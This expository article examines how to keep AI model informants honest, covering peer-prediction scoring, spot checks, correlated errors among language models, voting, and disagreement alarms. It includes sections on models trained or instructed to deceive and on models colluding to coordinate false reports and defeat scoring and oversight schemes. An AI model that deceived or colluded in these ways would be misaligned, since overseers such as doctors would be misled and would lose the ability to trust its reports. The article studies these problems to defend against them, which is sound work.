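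A high type assigns a two-thirds probability to the other model also being a high type. A low type is certain that the other is a high type, because only one model ever finds the warning sign. The scoring rule is again proper, but this time it is quadratic. Each model's report implies a probability for each of the two reports the other model could make. The model's score is twice the probability implied for the report the other model actually made, minus the sum of the squares of both probabilities.

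| | Other model reports clean data | Other model reports a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports clean data | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Model reports a warning | 1 | −1 |

If the other model is honest, a high type's expected score is ⅔ × 7/9 + ⅓ × 1/9 = 5/9 for honesty and ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 = 1/3 for lying. A low type's expected score is 1 for honesty and 7/9 for hiding the warning. Lying lowers either type's expected score by 2/9 of a point.

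That loss of 2/9 of a point will not deter a model that values the prescription at five points. To make the loss outweigh the stake, the designer has to multiply every score by more than 5 ÷ (2/9) = 22.5, which is feasible when the reward is only a training signal.

Bergemann and colleagues also subtract from each model's reward what the outcome is worth to it. In this example both types value the prescription equally, so the subtraction removes the stake completely and any positive factor is enough. When types value outcomes differently, a model that lies about its type has the wrong amount subtracted, so the factor must be large enough to outweigh the difference. Bergemann and colleagues proved that, with a large enough factor, a designer can get the models to carry out any rule they are capable of following.

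For this to work, the designer must know which types are possible, how much each could gain by lying, and what each believes about the others. Types must also differ in their beliefs. If one type put the chance that the other model had clean data at 70% and another put it at 68%, lying would lower a model's score by only 0.0008 points, and the factor would have to be 6,250. The designer would also need to know those beliefs very precisely. If the first type's true figure was 68.9%, it would score better by posing as the second type, and a larger factor would increase its gain from lying.

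### Rewards that depend on the gap between two actions

Bergemann and colleagues' second scheme works when the designer does not know the size of the models' biases but knows how the biases are related. Suppose two models each set the dose for one of two similar patients, and both know that the best dose for either patient is 40 milligrams. The hospital knows only that the models' biases are equal and opposite. If the biases are −10 and +10, the models will choose 30 and 50 milligrams without any constraint.

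The hospital now charges each model 4.5 times the square of the gap between the two doses. In the only equilibrium, the doses are 39 and 41. Each model would still like to move towards its preferred dose, but widening the gap would increase its charge by more than it gained. The 2-milligram gap is one-tenth of the difference between the biases, so the hospital can also work out that the biases were −10 and +10. A higher charge would bring both doses closer to 40.

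Penalising disagreement is enough here only because the biases are equal and opposite. If they were −5 and +15, the same penalty would produce doses of 44 and 46. If the hospital knew that the second bias was always three times as large as the first and in the opposite direction, it could restore the doses to 39 and 41 by setting the penalty at 2 times the squared gap for the first model and 7 times for the second.

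The hospital cannot choose the right charges without knowing how the models' biases are related. Biases of −10 and +10 leave the same gap as biases of −5 and +15, so no charge based on the gap alone can correct both pairs. If both biases were +10, each model would choose 50 milligrams and there would be no gap. Bergemann and colleagues' result requires the biases to have opposite signs and to lie on a known curve, so that either one determines the other. They leave open how best to link the rewards when any combination of biases is possible. Rival sponsors may well have opposite biases, but a hospital would rarely know the exact relationship between them.

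### A small model that scores larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Their designer does not need to know what each model believes, because a separate language model, called the expert, estimates how much one answer reveals about another. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. Several participating models write answers.
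2. The expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer, the target.
3. The expert reads another participant's answer, the source, and estimates the target's probability again.
4. The source's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
5. The process repeats for every pair of participants, and for every expert if there are several.

If reading the source raises the target's probability from 10% to 40%, the source scores ln 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the source scores −0.69. The reasoning is that a well-informed answer helps the expert guess what others will write, including their mistakes, while a deceptive answer misleads the expert.

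Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including medicine, law and mathematics. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This second round of training recovered most of the lost truthfulness, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and the training did not use the correct answers. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary model judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

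Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive answers when the same model gave both, depending on its instructions. The scores did this better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and they still worked well when the participants were more than 100 times its size. Ordinary model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the scores improve with the size gap because a weaker expert is less able to solve the problem itself and relies more on the source's answer, so honesty helps it more and deception does more damage. They found the same pattern when the participants came from different model families, and when the deception had emerged from training on human feedback instead of from instructions.

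The results were less consistent for particular pairings. When the participants had 7 billion parameters, an expert with 0.36 billion scored the honest version above the deceptive one on 79% of questions, but an expert with 3 billion did so on only 44%. An ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters was a better guide to which answers were correct. Its scores had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness, while the highest correlation for peer prediction was 0.19, with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction's correlation was negative. The method worked well in mathematics and biology, but in general knowledge, higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

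Qiu and colleagues recommend trying out several experts on questions with known answers, which a hospital could do with past cases. The deception tests used only models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, which are far weaker than today's best models. We don't yet know whether small experts can also expose those stronger models.

### Informants with different beliefs

These schemes can fail when an informant has information about its peers that the scorer lacks. Suppose model A in the first example has unfavourable records but also has information that model B tends to give generous reports, so A's estimate of the chance that B reports "favourable" is 75%. The hospital still assumes 54%. A's expected score is then −0.66 if it reports honestly and −0.57 if it reports "favourable". Lying scores higher because it makes the hospital's forecast of B's report more accurate.

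Miller and colleagues recommend asking informants for such background beliefs separately, preferably before they see the evidence. They admit that this doesn't solve the yes-man problem, which the economist Canice Prendergast analysed in 1993. An employee who has a hint of what the boss thinks will adjust his report towards it, and no scoring rule can fully separate his own evidence from the hint. Language models may often be in this position, because they have read much of the same text and can guess how other models will answer.

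In a different reply, Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium if all the participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium as long as there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same population, because a lie that exploits one expert's peculiar beliefs gains little from the rest. The result does not help if the whole population has the same blind spot.

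### When everybody says the same thing

Peer prediction also has equilibria in which the reports contain no information. In the first example, suppose both models always report "favourable" without reading any records. Each then scores ln 0.71, or −0.34. A model that switched to "unfavourable" would score ln 0.54, or −0.62, so neither gains by switching alone. If both reported honestly, their average score would also be lower, at −0.63.

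Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* why uninformative equilibria always exist. If nobody else's report depends on the evidence, an informant gains nothing by making its own report depend on it. People reported honestly in some laboratory tests, but in a 2014 experiment they settled on an uninformative equilibrium.

One reply is to score informants over many questions. In a scheme by Shnayder and others (2016), two informants earn a point if their answers to a question match. The scorer subtracts the rate at which they would match by chance, estimated from their answers to other questions. Suppose the doctor's two models are each correct for 80% of patients, make errors independently, and find drug A better as often as drug B.

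| How the models answer | Matches | Matches expected by chance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always drug A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Drug A for patients born in even months, drug B for the rest | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The scheme makes constant answers worthless, but the birth-month arrangement scores far better than honesty. Gao and colleagues' main objection is that informants can make agreements of this kind. Students who mark each other's essays, for example, could agree to go by length or grammatical mistakes, which they can see at a glance. Gao and colleagues proved that no scheme can guarantee that honesty scores best if it uses only the informants' reports and has no information about how their evidence is distributed. Such a scheme cannot distinguish the intended evidence from anything else the informants can all observe. Qiu and colleagues proved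 that, when participants share beliefs, no equilibrium gives a participant a higher score than honesty, but they assumed that each participant has only one private answer to report.

### Spot checks

Gao and colleagues proposed using a trusted evaluator to check a random sample of reports. The informant earns a reward for agreeing with the evaluator and a fixed payment when its report isn't checked. They compared this with a mixed scheme that uses peer prediction for the unchecked reports. They identified a condition under which the fixed-payment scheme needs fewer checks than the mixed one, and found that every applicable peer-prediction scheme they knew of satisfied it.

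The birth-month example shows why. Suppose a check always reveals the better drug, and a model earns one point for having named it. On checked patients, an honest model averages 0.30 points more than one using the birth-month rule, because it is right 80% of the time instead of 50%. If the hospital uses the multi-question score for unchecked patients, the model using the birth-month rule averages 0.32 points more on each of them, so the hospital would have to check more than half its patients before honesty scored higher overall. If models instead get a fixed number of points for each unchecked patient, the birth-month rule has no advantage on those patients, and even a few checks are enough for honesty to score higher.

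The reward must still be large enough to cover the model's effort and outweigh its sponsor's stake. If it is, honesty is the model's best choice whatever the other models do, so the doctor no longer has to hope that they settle on the right equilibrium. The same researchers used such a system for peer grading in a large class over three years and reported that it worked well.

Spot checks therefore seem the better choice for a doctor who can check some answers. Like a track record, though, they cover only questions that somebody can check. Peer prediction is most useful for questions that nobody can check, but it then has no trusted answers to protect it from collusion.

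### Defences against collusion

Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until the reports are in, then choosing at random which ones to compare with each other. This makes it harder for a small group to coordinate, but it does not help if every informant follows the same rule. They also suggest subtracting another informant's score from each informant's score, so that the rewards always add up to zero and the group cannot raise its total by colluding. Sponsored models could still gain from the prescriptions their false reports produced.

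Qiu and colleagues report initial experiments on groups with several deceivers. They used four copies of one model and varied how many they instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when there was one deceiver, but the deceivers scored higher when there were two or three. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher with two deceivers, and the results were mixed with three. With this smaller expert, a single copy would also generally have scored better by being honest, regardless of how many of the others were deceptive.

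These results suggest that a small expert can sometimes resist a deceptive majority, but they are a weak test of collusion. The deceptive copies had instructions to mislead but no plan for making their answers support one another. Models that collude, as some have in experiments, could agree on a false account in advance so that each answer helped the expert predict the next. Qiu and colleagues prove their theorems only for a participant that deceives alone, and leave guarantees against collusion to future research.

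## Shared errors and disagreement among language models

Language models can give the same wrong answer without coordinating. Two models that learned from the same text may have picked up the same mistake from it, and a doctor who sees them agree has no way to tell whether they have. How much she should trust their agreement depends on how often current models are wrong together.

### Agreement beyond chance

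Simply counting how often two models agree makes them look more alike than they are, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently. They will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

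(observed match − expected match) ÷ (1 − expected match).

If the two models are in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they overlap no more than independent models would, and a score of 1 means they are always right or wrong together.

Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, makes two changes. It treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its first choice. If one model gives drug A a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, CAPA counts them as nearly alike, although they would recommend different drugs.

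### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. One Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. On those questions, someone who consulted both models would almost never have seen them disagree.

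Some of this overlap comes from the questions, since one wrong option may be much more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match anyway. The correction is useful for studying what makes models similar, but the doctor should not make it, because two models that agree on the wrong drug mislead her even if they agree only because that answer was tempting.

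Several studies in 2026 examined panels of models that act as judges, for example by deciding which of two answers is better. They used the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, to calculate an effective number of independent judges, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several panels, including one of leading models from three companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) made the same calculation for a panel of 9 judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online shopping, made it for a panel of 21.

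| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, but it does not predict how accurate a majority will be. The three judges in the second row were each right about 92% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, when one of them is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if they erred independently.

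Newer models show a similar pattern. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test that includes classifying financial text, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each failed on 35 of 483 passages, 27 of them the same. Yet there were only two passages that all 44 models in the test got wrong, so weaker models were sometimes right where the two leaders were both wrong.

The overlap also varies greatly from task to task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other leading models averaged 0.90 with one another. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters typically show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting probably exaggerates the overlap, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster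 wrong in the same direction. A doctor therefore cannot assume that a figure measured for two models on one set of tasks applies to her own questions.

### Whether stronger models err more alike

Most of the evidence suggests that more accurate models share more errors. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for whether the models came from the same company. On the smaller of two leaderboards, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5 points more agreement on wrong answers, while coming from the same company added 2. On the larger one, accuracy added about 1 point and a shared company added 7. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

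Hossain and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the figures for the leading models.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this. Suppose two models err independently on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and the key is wrong on 3%. When the key is wrong, both models will usually be marked wrong, so their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.33 even though the true correlation is zero. The same mistakes in the key affect the measured correlation much less for weak models, which make many errors of their own. The trend is probably real, but benchmarks may make it look stronger than it is, especially where the right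 answer is a matter of human judgement.

Choosing models from different families seems to do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models from five families. To determine whether a model accepted a claim, they used a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe that share rose slightly. Two models can accept the same false claim just because both are often wrong, so choosing a more accurate second model may help more than choosing a less similar one.

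### Voting among models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested ways of combining answers when nobody can check them. They asked five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, each question 25 times. They tried taking a simple majority vote, weighting each answer by the model's stated confidence, and choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer.

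The last method uses the idea behind Prelec's truth serum and picks the answer that gets more votes than the group predicted. Suppose 80% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and on average they predict that 92% will say so. "No" gets 20% of the vote, more than the predicted 8%, so the method picks "no", which is correct. This works when a minority knows the truth and foresees the majority's mistake.

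The table averages the results over the models. Each vote is among 25 answers from a single model.

| Questions | One answer | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 72.0% | 73.6% | 73.8% | 74.0% |
| Common sense | 63.7% | 46.4% | 46.1% | 49.7% |
| Expert | 19.7% | 18.9% | 15.6% | 19.3% |
| Forecasts | 50.7% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

There were only 100 questions, so the small gains on factual questions could be due to chance. Every method did worse than guessing on the expert questions, probably because they came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers selected questions that leading models had got wrong. Some of the fall on common-sense questions may come from how the researchers scored the answers. Voting can cause a fall that large only if many wrong majorities were narrow, but changing how much randomness the models used altered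 the majority answer on just 1.5% of these questions.

Pooling all five models did not make any method reliable either. Stated confidence was a poor guide because it tracked other models' answers almost as closely as the truth. The models were also better at predicting each other's answers than at being right, so few of them could serve as the informed minority. Some pairs agreed well beyond chance, with a score of up to 0.35, even when the question was a random string of characters followed by a forced choice between four letters, so shared factual knowledge does not fully explain their similarity.

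These models are weaker than today's best, but voting often works poorly with stronger ones too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested all 455 possible trios from a set of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, a trio's majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones, mainly because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When the models were similar in accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 points.

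In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 classified students' difficulties in 100 pieces of tutoring dialogue. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with a consensus of human experts. The models' majority label scored 0.57 with the experts, slightly below the best single model. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, the panel outperformed each of its 21 judges, although it was equivalent to fewer than three independent judges.

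Voting across models works best on reasoning problems where wrong answers tend to differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took twelve candidate answers to each problem from one strong model and used agreement with other models to choose among them. On the benchmark with the largest gain, this method was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the strong model's own most common answer. Two models seldom reach the same wrong number by different mistakes, but they can make the same mistake. On an easier set of mathematics problems, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when models erred on the same problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

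Voting cannot find the right answer if every model is wrong. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger test missed the same 5.2% of problems in a standard mathematics set, though some of these may reflect errors in the answer key or the grading. The form of the question also affects how often every model is wrong. When Chen gave a group of models 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly, but without the options, all the models missed the same ten. A doctor who asks models which treatment is best should expect unanimous mistakes more often than one who asks them to choose between two drugs.

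*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) proposes checking the reasoning behind each different answer instead of counting votes, so a correct answer can be chosen even if only one model gives it. The method needs a checker stronger than the models it checks, and someone who already has the best available model has nothing stronger to use.

### What disagreement proves

Agreement between models proves very little, but disagreement can reveal errors without an answer key. If two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they differ on 30 of 100 such questions, they have made at least 30 errors among their 200 answers, so their average accuracy is at most 85%.

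The exact relationship for yes-or-no questions is

average accuracy = 1 − D/2 − J,

where D is the share of questions on which the models disagree and J is the share on which both are wrong. The doctor can count D but cannot see J. With 30 disagreements, J could be anything from 0 to 70%, so the average accuracy could be anything from 85% down to 15%.

The two sponsored models in the earlier example name their own sponsor's drug too often, and their D is 59%. The doctor could work out that their average accuracy is at most 70.5% without knowing any patient's outcome. The true figure is 67.5%, because both models are wrong for 3% of patients. The limit is close to the true figure here because the models have opposite biases and seldom make the same mistake.

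Disagreement is even more informative if she knows one model's accuracy. If the models differ on 30 of 100 questions and a check shows that model A was wrong on 5 of the 100, model B must have been wrong on between 25 and 35.

The upper limit also holds for questions with more than two options, as long as only one is right. Yang and Wang (2026) found, according to the fact-checking company Lenz, that leading models of similar accuracy give different answers on 16% to 38% of questions in two reasoning benchmarks. The average accuracy of such a pair is at most 92% at the lower rate of disagreement and 81% at the higher. Jordanova (2026) asked five leading models to rate 997 real claims from users on a five-point scale from true to false, and the models disagreed on 63% of them. If each claim has one correct rating, at least one model was wrong whenever they disagreed, so their average accuracy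 was at most about 87%.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this reasoning into an alarm. The user sets a minimum standard for the judges, and a program finds every combination of scores that could have produced the observed counts of agreements and disagreements. If no combination meets the standard, at least one judge has fallen short. For example, if the hospital requires both models to be right on at least 86 of 100 questions, they can make at most 28 errors in total, so 30 disagreements show that at least one of them has failed.

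This alarm has no false positives, because it goes off only when the standard is logically impossible to meet. But it doesn't identify which judge is failing, and it can miss failures. For example, two judges that gave the same wrong answer to every question would never set it off.

### Disagreement as a warning

The doctor can also use disagreement case by case to decide which recommendations need a closer look. The conference version of *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, similarly suggests polling models to flag questions for extra checking.

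She should first ask each model separately, without mentioning her own opinion or another model's answer. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), some small models that exchanged views came to agree confidently on false claims, and the pattern of connections between them made little difference. Once models have influenced each other, she may no longer see a disagreement that would have warned her.

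She then has to compare what the answers mean. "Paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are the same drug, while "5 mg" and "50 mg" look alike but could be the difference between a treatment and an overdose. One approach is to count two answers as the same only if each implies the other. Missing information should not count as a contradiction. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes software that detects invented references by looking them up in several databases. The software first raised an alarm when any database lacked the reference. Requiring a consensus among the databases instead, with nothing else changed, cut false alarms about fifteenfold.

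Next, she needs a threshold. With the five-point scale in Jordanova's study, she might ignore one-step differences, since the highest and lowest ratings differed by two or more steps on only 23% of claims. With several models, she can choose how many must agree before she accepts an answer. *A²Search* (2025) used four models to check whether evidence supported candidate answers, and people then reviewed the answers that passed.

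| Models that had to accept the answer | Share of answers that passed | Share of those that people also accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 27.3% | 64% |
| At least 2 | 17.3% | 79% |
| At least 3 | 9.4% | 96% |
| All 4 | 4.6% | 99% |

Moving from three models to four barely improved quality but halved the number of answers that passed. If the human judgements were right, requiring all four rejected about three-quarters of the good answers that the loosest rule kept. A simple majority is not always the best compromise. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) found that it was the best of several rules on 8 of 26 tasks, but worst or second-worst on four tasks where the individual checkers rejected most of the correct cases.

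Finally, someone has to settle the cases above the threshold. Using another model for this is risky. Goel and colleagues found that model judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. A person is a better choice, but may make some of the same mistakes as the models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that models trained on medical writing may have absorbed the same habits that mislead clinicians, such as fixing on a first impression. A hospital should therefore test its doctors and models on the same cases to see whether the doctors catch what the models miss.

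### Hits and false alarms

On a yes-or-no question, a disagreement always means that some model is wrong. But if the doctor normally follows model A, the alarm is useful only when A is the one at fault. The hit rate is the share of A's errors on which model B disagrees, and the false-alarm rate is the share of A's correct answers on which B disagrees. If both models have an error rate e and their errors have a correlation ρ, then

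hit rate = (1 − e)(1 − ρ), and false-alarm rate = e(1 − ρ).

Shared errors therefore reduce hits and false alarms in the same proportion. The first two rows below apply these formulas to the average accuracy and correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The third row uses the counts in *FinGREAT* and leaves out cases where both models were wrong in different ways.

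| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two answers, general questions | about 40% | about 4% |
| Choosing the better of two answers, safety questions | about 28% | about 12% |
| Classifying financial text, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | at least 23% | about 2% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often disagreement between two models exposes errors on false claims. With their probes, disagreement exposed 39% to 43% of the better model's errors. With the models' yes-or-no answers, it typically exposed 16% or less on three sets of claims, because the models tended to answer yes to everything. Across these tests, disagreement missed more than half of a good model's errors.

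Reviewing disagreements can still be worth the effort. Suppose models like those in the first row advise on 1,000 patients, and a specialist correctly settles every disagreement. The specialist reviews about 65 cases, and the number of wrong recommendations falls from 80 to 48. If the models' errors were independent, the specialist would have to review about 147 cases, but only 6 errors would remain.

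False alarms matter most when errors are rare. In *HALLMARK*, individual models checking references had false-alarm rates of 5% to 70%. If 2% of references are invented, only about one in six of the most precise model's warnings is correct. For some other models, fewer than one in 35 is correct, and a busy doctor would soon learn to ignore such warnings.

### Unanimous errors

A check that flags disagreement among models will miss any error they all make, whatever its threshold. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 questions about writing systems to four models and found 172 on which all four gave the same wrong answer. Someone who sees only the models' answers cannot tell whether unanimous errors come from shared training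 or from deliberate coordination.

She also can't rely on a low average correlation, because some of the judges can still fail together. Hossain and colleagues altered an answer key to imitate a group of biased judges doing this. As they altered more answers, the average correlation across all ten judges fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. The accuracy of its strongest majorities also fell, to 79%.

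Gorbett and colleagues found a way to expose some unanimous errors without an answer key, by asking each question in two opposite forms. If a model accepts both "drug A works better than drug B" and "drug B works better than drug A", it is wrong about at least one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error even though they never disagreed. Across three sets of claims, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and these contradictions proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. A model that consistently favours drug A will accept the first statement and reject the second, so this test can't detect a sponsor's influence.

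They also trained a detector to pick out shared errors from the models' internal activity. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claims, but only about 65% on new kinds. The detector also needs access to a model's internal activity, which providers of commercial models rarely give.

The doctor can also check some of the cases on which the models agree. If she picks 100 unanimous recommendations at random, determines which drug was better in each case and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such recommendations are wrong. This check can catch errors from both shared training and coordination, provided the models cannot identify which cases she will check.

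## Why informants might collude and what that does to the guarantees

Most of the guarantees described so far concern equilibria, in which no informant gains by changing its own strategy alone. Two informants might still gain by changing their strategies together.

### Lies that only work together

Suppose two models advise a doctor whether to prescribe an expensive new drug or an old generic, and each model gains 5 points when she prescribes the new drug. The hospital tries to keep them honest by punishing disagreement. If the models agree, the doctor follows their advice. If they disagree, she prescribes the generic and the hospital deducts 3 points from each model. The table shows what models A and B gain when the generic would be better for the patient.

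| | B names the generic | B names the new drug |
|---|---|---|
| A names the generic | 0, 0 | −3, −3 |
| A names the new drug | −3, −3 | 5, 5 |

Honesty is an equilibrium, because a model that lies alone loses 3 points. But if both lie, each gains 5 points, and neither then has a reason to go back to the truth. The penalty discourages a model from being the only honest one as well as from lying alone, and raising it to 30 points would strengthen both effects.

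Debate looks safer, because one debater can win only if the other loses. Suppose the winner gets 10 points, and each debater also gains 1 point if the doctor prescribes the new drug. When the generic is better, honest debaters both name it and each wins half the time, for an average of 5 points. If they agreed to both argue for the new drug, each would average 6. But if lies are easy to refute, either debater could name the generic instead, expose the other and get 10 points, which in a single debate is 4 more than by keeping the agreement.

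The agreement can last if the same debaters meet repeatedly and remember what happened. A debater that breaks it gains 4 points now but loses 1 point in each later debate because its opponent stops cooperating. A debater therefore does better by keeping the agreement if it expects more than four further debates of this kind.

### What holds an agreement together

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews what economists know about collusion between firms. Collusion is easier when a few firms deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish any that stop cooperating. High stakes, weak outside monitoring and barriers to new competitors also make it easier. For example, three French mobile operators all avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company entered the market, and then each launched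 a low-cost brand.

Colluders can coordinate without talking, by watching and matching each other's moves. This is one reason competition specialists often recommend sealed bids over open auctions, where a cartel can spot and punish a defector immediately. A doctor can get a similar benefit by questioning each model privately, without revealing what the others said.

Side payments allow one party to buy another's silence. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1986) studied a supervisor who can hide evidence about a worker but cannot forge it. If the worker can pay the supervisor to hide the evidence, the employer has to offer the supervisor at least as much to reveal it. Similarly, if drug A's sponsor would lose 5 points when evidence of a side effect is reported, the hospital may have to give model B 5 points for reporting it.

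*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) examines schemes that reward or punish each informant based on another's report. In its model, a government asks two people how much they value a public project. If the two valuations are correlated, the government can make each person's tax depend on the other's answer. It then learns the truth from both and leaves neither with any net benefit. This works if they act separately, but gives them a strong reason to collude.

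Laffont and Martimort then add an outsider who collects both people's private information, tells them what to report and arranges payments between them. The government can still make collusion pointless, but when the two people's valuations are weakly correlated, it must build less than the ideal amount and leave some benefit to people who value the project highly. If the valuations are independent, collusion does not leave the government worse off, because neither person knows more about the other than the government does.

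The scoring scheme that Bergemann and colleagues apply to two informants has a similar weakness. In the earlier example of a drug that may be dangerous, honest models score 2/3 of a point on average, but they would score 7/9 if both always reported clean data. If the hospital multiplies all scores by 25 to outweigh the sponsors' stake, the gain from lying together also grows, from 0.11 to 2.8 points. But a model that had found the warning sign would do slightly better by reporting it, so the pair would need a way to enforce their agreement.

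### Which AI informants could collude

These conditions apply differently depending on how the doctor's informants are related.

| Condition | Copies of one model | Different models from one provider | Models from rival providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Yes, in effect one | Yes, one company controls them | Often, if few companies build leading models |
| Repeated dealings and memory | Only if the system stores past sessions | Through the provider, between versions | Through the providers, between versions |
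| Private channel | Hardly needed, since copies respond alike | Available through training and instructions | Only if someone connects the models or they share a cue |
| Side payments | Unnecessary if they share an interest | Unnecessary, since one company gets the profits | Possible between companies, or as exchanged favours |

As Collina and colleagues point out, today's models keep little memory between sessions, so a model usually cannot punish another for breaking a collusive agreement in an earlier session. Its provider can do so by changing the next version. Collina and colleagues expect AI agents to keep more memory in future, which would let the agents enforce agreements themselves.

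Copies of one model are the hardest case to classify. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) counts agents as colluding only if they communicate, explicitly or implicitly. By that definition, two copies that independently tell the doctor the same lie are not colluding, but they still mislead her, so she should treat them as one informant.

Models are also easy to copy and alter. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could escape a penalty on "Model A" by releasing a slightly changed "Model A.1". The same problem affects colluders, since a model cannot rely on a partner's past behaviour if the provider may have replaced that partner.

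### Joint moves under market alignment

Market alignment gives the doctor some protection even against collusion. Collina and colleagues' proof covers only providers that change policy one at a time, so the result below is not one of their theorems, but it follows from their inequality. It uses the same assumptions as their first theorem, which limits the doctor's loss to 2ε.

1. In equilibrium, each provider does at least as well as it would if it switched to an honest model.
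2. If every provider does at least as well under collusion as in that equilibrium, the weighted average of their payoffs is at least as high as it would be under honesty.
3. Apart from a constant, that average is always within ε of the doctor's payoff. She therefore does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model.

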